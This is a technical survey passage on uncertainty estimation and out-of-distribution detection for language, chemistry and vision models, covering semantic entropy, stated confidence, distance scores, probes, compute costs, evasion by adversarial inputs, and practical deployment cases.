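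AP-OOD, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, still represents each text by one vector, but computes it as a weighted average of the token features. A token's weight grows with the dot product of its features and a learned vector $w$. With $w = (1, 1)$, the familiar tokens have dot products of 2 and −2, so their weighted average lies close to (1, 1). The unfamiliar tokens both have a dot product of 0, so they get equal weights and still average (0, 0), far enough from (1, 1) to tell the two texts apart easily.

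A single Gaussian may also have the wrong shape. Researchers can fit a separate Gaussian to each class of an image classifier's features, but text generation has no classes. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the hidden states of translation models form several clusters, so the overall mean can lie in a gap between them.

### What the reference set stands for

For the news summariser, the reference set is a sample of the fine-tuning data, so distance measures how much an article differs from those data. A general-purpose model has no equivalent set. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) therefore build one from the model's own answers to a set of questions. They keep the answers that pass a quality check and fit a Gaussian to the hidden states of the tokens in those answers.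 They argue that the pretraining data, even if public, would be a poor reference because a model can perform badly on parts of them.

A large distance then means that an answer is unlike earlier good answers, not necessarily that it is unlike the training data. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) makes the same distinction for inputs, using OOD to mean different from the reference set used in deployment, not absent from pretraining. If a hospital fits a score to past questions from patients, the score may flag a sonnet that the model can handle well. It may also accept a question about a drug that doesn't exist, because the question resembles the past ones.

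### Token probabilities and semantic entropy

The simplest implicit measure is the probability that the model gives to its own answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each also give 0.36, so long answers look uncertain even when every token is likely. Perplexity corrects for this by using the average log probability per token:

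$$\text{log perplexity} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x),$$

where $x$ is the input and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer. The typical token probability is 0.71 in the first answer and 0.95 in the second.

Both measures treat different wordings as different answers. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning instead. Researchers give the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They usually test this with a smaller language model. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers.

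Suppose four of five answers name Paris, in different words, and one names Lyon. The semantic entropy is $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.72$ bits. Counting every wording as a separate answer would give 2.32 bits, the maximum for five answers. A common variant weights answers by their probability instead of counting them equally.

Five samples give only a rough estimate. If the model names Lyon 20% of the time and Paris otherwise, about a third of five-answer samples will contain only Paris and have a measured entropy of zero. Semantic entropy also measures total uncertainty, as defined in the earlier entropy split, because all the answers come from one set of parameters. A request to name any French city can produce a high value even when every answer is right.

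The opposite failure, low measured uncertainty about a wrong answer, matters more for safety. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SelfCheckGPT, another method that compares sampled answers, can fail when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy also misses the error in that case, because it is zero when all the sampled answers have the same meaning. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as detecting only some hallucinations (unsupported or false statements).

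### Stated confidence

A user can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This needs no access to probabilities or hidden states, so it works with any commercial model. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each and compared the stated confidence $p_i$ with whether the answer was right ($y_i = 1$) or wrong ($y_i = 0$). Their main measure was the Brier score:

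$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score of a model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence.

However, the Brier score depends on both calibration and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.25, which is worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. A score above 0.1875 therefore doesn't prove poor calibration. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was far above its accuracy on two of the four kinds of question, which is more direct evidence of poor calibration.

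Fifty of the questions were about facts that a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. These questions come closest to testing models on unfamiliar inputs. The stronger models usually gave about 25% confidence in their answers, although they were right more often than that. This caution is encouraging, but the questions are easy to recognise as unanswerable, unlike a plausible question about an invented drug.

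Current models can still be very overconfident on ordinary questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions by gathering evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. When the evidence was buried, it gave 118 such answers with almost the same confidence, and 81.4% were right. Nearly all its answers were in this top range, so discarding those below 90% would have removed few of the wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated.

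### Where probes belong

A probe is a small model trained to predict from a language model's hidden states whether an answer is right. The user collects answers, labels them right or wrong, and trains the probe on these labels and the hidden states for each answer. SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, uses a small neural network as the probe.

Probes are explicit measures under the unchanged-predictor rule, because removing the probe doesn't change the language model's answers. A probe learns whatever distinguishes errors from correct answers, so it needs examples of errors, whereas a distance score needs only a reference set. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) instead groups methods by where they get their information, so it lists the probe SAPLMA alongside Mahalanobis distance.

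Semantic entropy and stated confidence are implicit measures because they are based on the model's own answers. Semantic entropy also uses a smaller model, but only to group the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy probes are explicit estimates of this implicit measure. They estimate semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, which avoids repeated sampling.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) computes the entropy of the model's prediction at each token and tests whether these values fit the pattern in a reference set of sound answers. The method is a borderline case because the entropies are implicit measures, but the score is explicit, like ViM's, since it comes from a separate comparison step.

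### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Distance-based measures have performed best on models trained for one task. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that density scores often outperform ensembles and dropout in text classifiers. By contrast, Li and colleagues tested four logit-based scores on BART, and none separated image captions from the genres the model was trained on.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the news-summary test with newer methods. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing other texts from BBC articles. The first two scores use the hidden states of the input, and the last two use the token probabilities of the summary.

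| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, averaged tokens | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| AP-OOD | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Perplexity | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.826 | 0.779 |
| Average token entropy | 0.598 | 0.769 | 0.934 | 0.871 |

Every score detected Reddit stories and dialogues better than news from other publishers, and averaging over tokens hurt detection most on that news. At the threshold that accepts 95% of BBC articles, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while AP-OOD accepted 13%.

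Perplexity ranked CNN and Daily Mail articles as more familiar than BBC ones. Ren and colleagues found the same, with an AUROC of 0.424. Their model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this can have a high probability whatever the article is about, which may partly explain why perplexity fails here.

Results for translation were less consistent. Both groups trained the same type of translation model on the same English–French collection and tested perplexity on the same kinds of OOD text. On information technology texts, the AUROC was 0.343 in the earlier study and 0.913 in the later one. The earlier model trained for 2 million steps and the later one for 100,000, which may explain part of the difference. How well perplexity works on one trained model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another, even for the same task.

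Saghir tested general-purpose models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, which is very small by current standards. The reference sets contained 200 to 250 ordinary messages, and the OOD inputs were spam, hate speech, toxic chats or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. One score based on hidden states detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but mostly because spam messages differ in length from ordinary ones. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.530.

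A second problem, which remained after matching for length, was that distance ranked hateful messages as slightly more familiar than ordinary ones. This distance was based on nine features of how the hidden states change between layers, and its AUROC on hate speech was 0.444. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features did contain useful information.

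The reason is that a group's average squared distance from the reference mean has two parts:

$$\text{average squared distance} = (\text{distance of the group's centre})^2 + \text{spread around that centre}.$$

Suppose ordinary messages are normally distributed on some feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and hateful ones with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The average squared distance from the ordinary mean is 1 for the ordinary messages and $0.5^2 + 0.25 = 0.5$ for the hateful ones, and the AUROC is 0.41. The hateful messages are closer on average because their smaller variance outweighs the shift in their mean. This kind of distance does not always fail, and it detected spam and attempts to bypass safeguards well, but a user can't tell which case applies without labelled examples.

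*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty measures on Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models, using some questions about things that don't exist. These questions are all unfamiliar, so the measures were judged by whether uncertainty was higher when the model accepted the false premise than when it rejected it. The ranking of the measures depended heavily on the model. Kendall's rank correlation between models averaged 0.30, compared with 0.66 for short factual questions. Measures based on contradictions between sampled answers also did worse on these questions than on the factual ones.

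### Tests on ordinary wrong answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores can identify poor answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They rejected the most uncertain answers first and measured how much the average quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to random rejection and 1 to a perfect ranking. Distances computed from averaged tokens scored close to 0 on most data sets. Token-level distances did better, especially when taken from the middle layers and measured against good answers only.

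The final scores combine token-level distances from all layers with the probability of the answer. One version uses linear regression, and the other, a hybrid, uses a separately tuned rule. The table covers questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), science questions (SciQ) and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). Where a cell has two values, the first is for scores fitted on the same data set and the second is for scores fitted only on other data sets.

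| Score | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.277 | 0.582 | 0.405 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.171 | 0.466 | 0.220 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0.112 / 0.009 | 0.388 / 0.091 | 0.481 / −0.097 |
| Distance and probability, regression | 0.353 / 0.122 | 0.542 / 0.598 | 0.816 / 0.681 |
| Distance and probability, hybrid | 0.308 / 0.283 | 0.653 / 0.644 | 0.609 / 0.770 |

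The probe was nearly useless on data sets it had not been trained on, while the hybrid score remained the best or close to it. These data sets were unfamiliar to the probe, but not necessarily to Llama. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) also found, using Llama 3 8B, that a confidence-based score outperformed a probe outside the training domain. Its explanation is that a probe depends on many raw features, some of which are new in the other domain, whereas confidence reduces those features to a single number.

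Plain answer probability beat semantic entropy on all three data sets and required no extra sampling. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, answer probability scored 0.687, slightly above semantic entropy at 0.669, and the regression reached 0.702. Distance therefore adds little for some kinds of question.

Agnimo and colleagues got worse results with distance measures. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version each ranked among the five worst measures in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Agnimo and colleagues suggest this is because the same model produces both false and true answers, so the hidden states for a false answer need not be unusual. The low rankings agree with Vazhentsev and colleagues' results for averaged tokens, but don't rule out that their combined scores are useful.

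No measure was reliable on every task. When Llama 2 13B answered from a supplied text, answer length predicted unsupported statements with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty measure. Unsupported statements appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth. The models in this study date from 2023, and Vazhentsev and colleagues tested none with more than 9 billion parameters, so neither study shows how hidden-state scores perform in the largest current models.

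Calibrating a model's confidence on one kind of question may not make it reliable on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested models that reason at length before answering, with calibration and test questions in different languages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.14 for raw token probabilities and 0.08 for the paper's best method that needs only one answer per question. But when the type of mathematics problem changed between calibration and testing, a variant that relied on token probabilities did worse than no calibration.

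Results also depend on which answers a test counts as failures. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates answers that express uncertainty from two kinds of hallucination. One kind varies between samples, and the other, which the paper calls confabulation, contains no verbal sign of doubt. Uncertainty-based methods were best at detecting the answers that expressed uncertainty, and in one setting they missed half of the confabulations. Scores based on hidden states detected confabulations better than scores based on the wording of the answer. A test that combines all three groups can make a method look good at detecting hallucinations because it detects answers that express uncertainty.

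## Choosing by cost, robustness and interpretability

No measure has been the most accurate on every task, so the choice often depends on practical constraints. Someone who receives only text from a commercial language model can't measure distances in its feature space, and a buyer of a finished network usually can't train four more like it for an ensemble. Users also need to know how much a score depends on its settings, whether somebody could evade it, and whether it helps a person judge a flagged case.

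### What each method costs

The table gives training and prediction costs as multiples of the cost of one ordinary model.

| Method | Training | Each prediction | Extra storage | Access needed | Fits a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 1× | 1× | None | Outputs | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours | 1× | 1× plus a search | Training data or their features | Training data, often features | Yes |
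| Mahalanobis distance | 1× plus one pass over the data | 1× plus a distance per class | Class means and a covariance matrix | Features, labelled training data | Yes |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation | 1× plus one pass over the data | 1× plus a matrix product | Covariance of the last layer's weights | Weights, features, training data | Yes |
| Monte Carlo dropout, *T* passes | 1× | Up to *T*× | None | Weights | If it has dropout layers |
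| Ensemble of *M* models | *M*× | *M*× | *M* − 1 more models | Full training set-up | Only as one member |
| SNGP or DUQ | 1× or more | About 1× | Small matrices | Full training set-up | No |
| Split conformal prediction | 1× | 1× | One cut-off | Outputs, labelled calibration data | Yes |

The members of an ensemble can run at the same time on separate machines, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Dropout can take less computation than *T* full passes if only the last few layers use it, because the user can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the rest.

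Distance methods differ greatly in how much memory they use. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images takes about 10.5 gigabytes, and an exact nearest-neighbour search takes 2.6 billion multiplications per input. The Mahalanobis distance needs only 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, which take about 25 megabytes.

A method that uses less memory isn't always faster. Pasarkar and Dieng found that the relative Mahalanobis distance was over 80 times slower than the Vendi Novelty Score on ResNet-50, but only about 12.5 times slower on Swin-T and 6 times slower on ViT-B/16, which are both transformers. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and the transformers have 768, so the covariance matrix for ResNet-50 has about seven times as many entries. All these timings come from one type of graphics processor.

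Part of the gap is probably avoidable. With 2,048 features, computing the distance to each of 1,000 classes separately takes about 4.2 billion multiplications. If the classes share a covariance matrix, the user can rescale the features once and then compute only a Euclidean distance for each class. The total is then about 10 million multiplications, including the background distance.

A logit-based score takes 0.59 milliseconds on ResNet-50, nearly all of it spent running the network. Multiplying that time gives estimates of about 3 milliseconds for five such networks run one after another and about 30 for 50 full dropout passes. Both estimates are well below the 65 milliseconds that the relative Mahalanobis distance takes, so an explicit measure isn't necessarily faster than an implicit one.

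Scores that come with explanations can also take longer. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, score an input by its distance to counterfactuals, which are nearby points that the network assigns to other classes. If $z$ is the input's feature vector, $c_j$ its counterfactual for class $j$, $\hat y$ the predicted class, $\mu$ the average of the training features and $C$ the number of classes, the score is

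$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq \hat y}\frac{\lVert c_j - z\rVert}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert}.$$

A low score suggests that an input is OOD, because OOD inputs tend to lie closer to the decision boundaries. With 100 classes, calculating the score took 8.74 milliseconds per input, compared with roughly 0.53 for fDBD, a method that approximates the distance to the boundaries. Using only 50 of the classes reduced the calculation time by 4.21 milliseconds and barely affected FPR@95.

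Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, found that very few papers report run times and even fewer consider the worst case. If a robot has 50 milliseconds to decide whether to brake, a detector that averages 5 milliseconds but can take 80 will occasionally respond too late.

How much access a method needs to the model can matter more than its speed. Jeliazkova and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods typically require retraining and ensembles require several models, whereas conformal prediction needs only predictions and a calibration set. A laboratory that uses somebody else's model can therefore compute its own intervals if it has measurements for enough compounds.

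### Sensitivity to settings

Distance scores depend on the descriptors, the number of neighbours and the threshold. Jeliazkova and colleagues note that two tools can therefore give the same compound different reliability scores, with no objective way to compare them.

Suppose a molecule's five nearest training compounds are at distances of 0.15, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. Its average distance to the nearest $k$ compounds is 0.15 for $k = 1$, 0.40 for $k = 3$ and 0.48 for $k = 5$. If the limits for these averages are 0.35, 0.42 and 0.45, the molecule is inside the domain for $k = 1$ and $k = 3$ but outside it for $k = 5$. A chemist who tries several values of $k$ can label such a molecule "borderline", which is more informative than a verdict from one arbitrary $k$.

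Counterfactual distance also depends on how the user searches for counterfactuals. Stoica and colleagues compared two search methods. NNCE takes the nearest training example with a different prediction, and NICE tries to find a closer counterfactual by copying only some of that example's features. NICE had a lower average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 (25.8% versus 29.5%), but NNCE did better on CIFAR-100 (13.8% versus 22.3%).

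A score that works well on one network may work poorly on another. In Pasarkar and Dieng's ImageNet tests, SCALE, which rescales a network's activations, did better than the Vendi score on ResNet-50. But averaged over ResNet-50 and the two transformers, its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.817 for the highest class probability. The argument for SCALE depends on familiar inputs activating the network more strongly than OOD inputs, which isn't always true of transformers.

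Implicit measures depend on settings too. In the straight-line example, adding an intercept to the model raised the standard deviation at an unmeasured point from 0 to 0.72. Dropout also adds randomness to every prediction. If the predicted probability of toxicity varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is 0.06 with ten passes and 0.02 with 100. With ten passes, a molecule near the threshold may therefore be accepted in one run and rejected in the next. A distance computed from a fixed network is the same each time, although retraining the network can change it.

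### Inputs shaped to look familiar

Some people want to make unusual inputs look ordinary, such as spammers trying to get past a filter. Papernot and Frosst discuss this problem for deep k-nearest neighbours, a method from the late 2010s, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*. At every layer of a network, the method finds the $k$ training examples whose representations are closest to that of the input, then checks whether their labels agree with the prediction.

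With four layers and $k = 5$, there are 20 neighbours. If 14 of them are labelled "3", the prediction "3" has six mismatches. The method compares this count with the counts for a set of calibration examples. If 2% of those examples have more than six mismatches, the prediction has a "credibility" of 0.02. The method predicts the class with the highest credibility. This class may differ from the network's answer, so the method is an implicit measure based on distance under the unchanged-predictor rule.

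Papernot and Frosst tested the method on pictures of traffic signs with small changes designed to cause errors. The network misclassified many of these pictures. Its softmax confidence was above 0.9 for most of them, while credibility was mostly around 0.2. Such changes usually have a small effect in the early layers, where the neighbours still come from the correct class, and a larger effect in the later layers, where they come from the wrong class.

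However, those changes targeted only the network's prediction. An attacker who also targets the credibility check can try to make an input resemble the wrong class at every layer. Papernot and Frosst found that this can work on pictures of house numbers, but that many of the resulting pictures were ambiguous because the changes had altered the digit itself.

Implicit measures can also be fooled by deliberately changed inputs. Softmax confidence is easy to manipulate, and a changed input can lead every member of an ensemble to the same wrong answer. A fair test of robustness therefore has to assume that whoever changes the inputs knows how the detector works. The same weakness can appear without bad intent, such as when a program searches for the molecules with the best predicted properties.

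### Explaining a flag with training examples

A chemist can explain a nearest-neighbour distance by listing the nearest compounds. For the molecule with the strange ring, the list might show three training compounds at distances of about 0.6, with their structures and measured toxicities. The chemist can see that none contains the ring and judge whether the ring is likely to matter. A range check is even easier to explain, because it identifies the descriptor that is out of range. A large Mahalanobis distance in a network's feature space is harder to explain, because the individual features usually have no obvious meaning.

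Ensemble disagreement provides no such example, so the chemist can't use it to see what is missing from the training data. A random forest is a partial exception, because the chemist can look up which training compounds share leaves with the new molecule.

Stoica and colleagues show the user the nearest training examples from the predicted class and from other classes. They trained a network on the digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it classified as a 3. The closest 3s looked rather different from the 8, and some of the 2s were closer to it in feature space than any 3. A user who sees these examples side by side may realise that the input is not one of the known digits. However, the detector had an FPR@95 of 44% in this test, so a user who looks only at flagged cases would miss the explanations for many unfamiliar digits.

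Showing the nearest training examples for accepted inputs could expose some of these failures. If feature collapse gives a picture of a dog the same features as a cat, the nearest examples will all be cats. A person who compares them with the original picture will notice the mismatch, because the picture still contains details that the network's features lost. This helps less with brain signals and other data that people can't easily judge by eye.

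It is less clear whether such explanations lead to better decisions. Papernot and Frosst argue that seeing the relevant training records would help a clinician avoid trusting a diagnosis blindly or distrusting it completely, but they did not test this with clinicians. Stoica and colleagues claim that their examples reduce over-reliance on the model, but they support this only with case studies and leave user studies to future work.

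A direct test would give two groups of clinicians the same predictions and uncertainty scores, but show the nearest examples to only one group. Researchers would then count how many wrong predictions each group rejects and how many correct ones it accepts. The examples could also make a wrong prediction more convincing. Seeing that an X-ray is close to several healthy ones in the network's feature space might reassure a clinician even when the network has missed a small tumour.

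### What reviewers require

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes guidance on validating chemical models, expects every such model to have a defined applicability domain. Jeliazkova and colleagues quote its definition, which says the domain describes whether the model will predict a property of a specific chemical "with a given reliability". Developers usually use similarity to the training compounds as a proxy for this reliability. A developer who states only a distance limit has defined a domain, but to meet the OECD definition they also need evidence that predictions inside the limit are reliable. The domain should be specific to the model, so two models trained on the same compounds may need different domains.

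Many published models lack even a distance limit. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* (Iwan, Grisoni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 155 studies that predict how drugs affect ion channels in the heart. Blocking one of these channels can cause a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, and at least four drugs left the market around 2000 for this reason. Only 29 of the studies (18.7%) assessed the applicability domain, mostly with descriptor ranges, leverage or distance to the training set. Six (3.9%) estimated uncertainty, with methods such as Gaussian processes, dropout and ensembles. Iwan and colleagues report that both practices are becoming more common, particularly in studies that offer a prediction tool to other users.

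Heart-channel models also show why a domain check can't replace an uncertainty estimate. Researchers can feed the predictions into a simulation of the heart's electrical activity, which needs to know what fraction of a channel a drug blocks. In the simplest case, this fraction is

$$\frac{C}{C + \text{IC}_{50}},$$

where $C$ is the drug's concentration and $\text{IC}_{50}$ is the concentration that blocks half the channel's activity. If $C$ is 0.3 and the predicted $\text{IC}_{50}$ is 1, the drug blocks 23%. If the prediction interval runs from 0.3 to 3, the fraction could be anywhere from 9% to 50%, and the researchers can run the simulation over that whole range. A label of "inside the domain" provides no range to use.

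For robots and vehicles, developers usually present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The case applies only within the operational design domain, the conditions for which they designed the system. Hodge and colleagues stress that this domain differs from the training distribution. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may still be OOD for a network that saw too few examples.

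Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat "in-distribution" as if it meant "safe". A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may still avoid obstacles under a black one, so stopping it there would achieve nothing. A detector that is right 99% of the time may still be unacceptable if the 1% it gets wrong includes serious hazards. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, which could slow the system down and lead operators to ignore the alarms.

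They also conclude, citing earlier work, that ensembles and dropout don't approximate Bayesian uncertainty well enough for most safety-critical systems in operation. They consider both methods suitable for verification before deployment and for systems with low safety requirements. This is an expert judgement, not the result of a new comparison, and it doesn't imply that a distance score would be sufficient. They recommend using several kinds of monitor and planning a response to each alert. For example, a blurred picture of a known sign may need a different response from a sign that was not in the network's training data.

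### A small chemical data set

Suppose a chemist has toxicity measurements for 500 molecules and wants to screen 2,000 new ones. Computing time and memory hardly matter here. The fingerprints of the 500 molecules take up 64 kilobytes, checking them against all the new molecules takes a million comparisons, and an ordinary computer can train a random forest on them in seconds.

Labelled data are the main constraint. Setting aside 100 molecules for calibration would leave only 400 for training, so the chemist should combine several splits, as Hosni and colleagues did with Venn-ABERS. A random forest with calibrated probabilities and a three-nearest-neighbour check would flag both ambiguous and unfamiliar molecules. For a numerical property, a Gaussian process would also be practical, because its covariance matrix would have only 250,000 entries.

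For each flagged molecule, the chemist can look at its three nearest neighbours. If 600 of the 2,000 molecules fall outside the domain, testing them all in the laboratory may cost too much. Testing a few from each unfamiliar family would still extend the training set where it is weakest. A report to a regulator should state the fingerprint, the number of neighbours and the threshold, and give error rates inside and outside the domain.

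### A fixed vision model

A hospital has bought a network that classifies chest X-rays. It can read the network's 1,024 features but can't retrain it, which rules out SNGP, DUQ and an ensemble of similar networks. Dropout is possible only if the network has dropout layers and the software lets the hospital switch them on. The natural choice is to measure distance in feature space and use the class probability to catch ambiguous images.

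If the hospital has only 600 suitable X-rays, it can't use the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, because a covariance matrix for 1,024 features has no inverse when it is estimated from fewer than 1,024 images. The hospital could first reduce the number of features or use nearest neighbours instead. If it uses 400 X-rays as the reference set and the other 200 to set the threshold, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images is the 191st smallest of the 200 scores.

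These X-rays come from the hospital, not from the network's training data, so a low distance means only that an image is typical of the hospital. All of the hospital's images could be OOD for the network, so the hospital needs to check the network's accuracy on labelled X-rays of its own before relying on the distance. It also needs permission to store other patients' images if it wants to show the nearest ones to a radiologist.

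If the vendor provides only class probabilities, the hospital can still calibrate them or use conformal prediction. It could also measure distances with a different network, which would identify some unusual images but wouldn't show whether the vendor's network handles them correctly.

### A high-volume service

Suppose a website uses a ResNet-50 to classify 100 million uploaded pictures a day. The table uses Pasarkar and Dieng's timings for every method except the ensemble, whose figure is five times that of the logit-based score.

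| Measure | Milliseconds per picture | Processor-hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-based score | 0.59 | 16 |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 0.78 | 22 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.95 | 82 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance, as timed | 64.66 | 1,796 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance would need about 75 graphics processors running continuously, while the Vendi score would need less than one. A two-stage system could calculate the Vendi score for every picture and run the ensemble only on the most suspect 5%. This would take about 0.93 milliseconds per picture on average, or 26 processor-hours a day. However, unfamiliar pictures that the Vendi score misses would never reach the ensemble.

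Human review would soon become the main cost. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar pictures would produce about five million false alarms a day. Even a 0.1% rate would produce about 100,000, and checking each for ten seconds would take about 278 hours a day. The service therefore needs an automatic response for most flags, such as showing the picture to fewer people until someone reviews it.

Evasion is also more likely here than in the chemist's laboratory, because some users benefit if a forbidden picture gets through. The service can make evasion harder by hiding the scores from users and limiting how often they can upload slight variations of the same picture.
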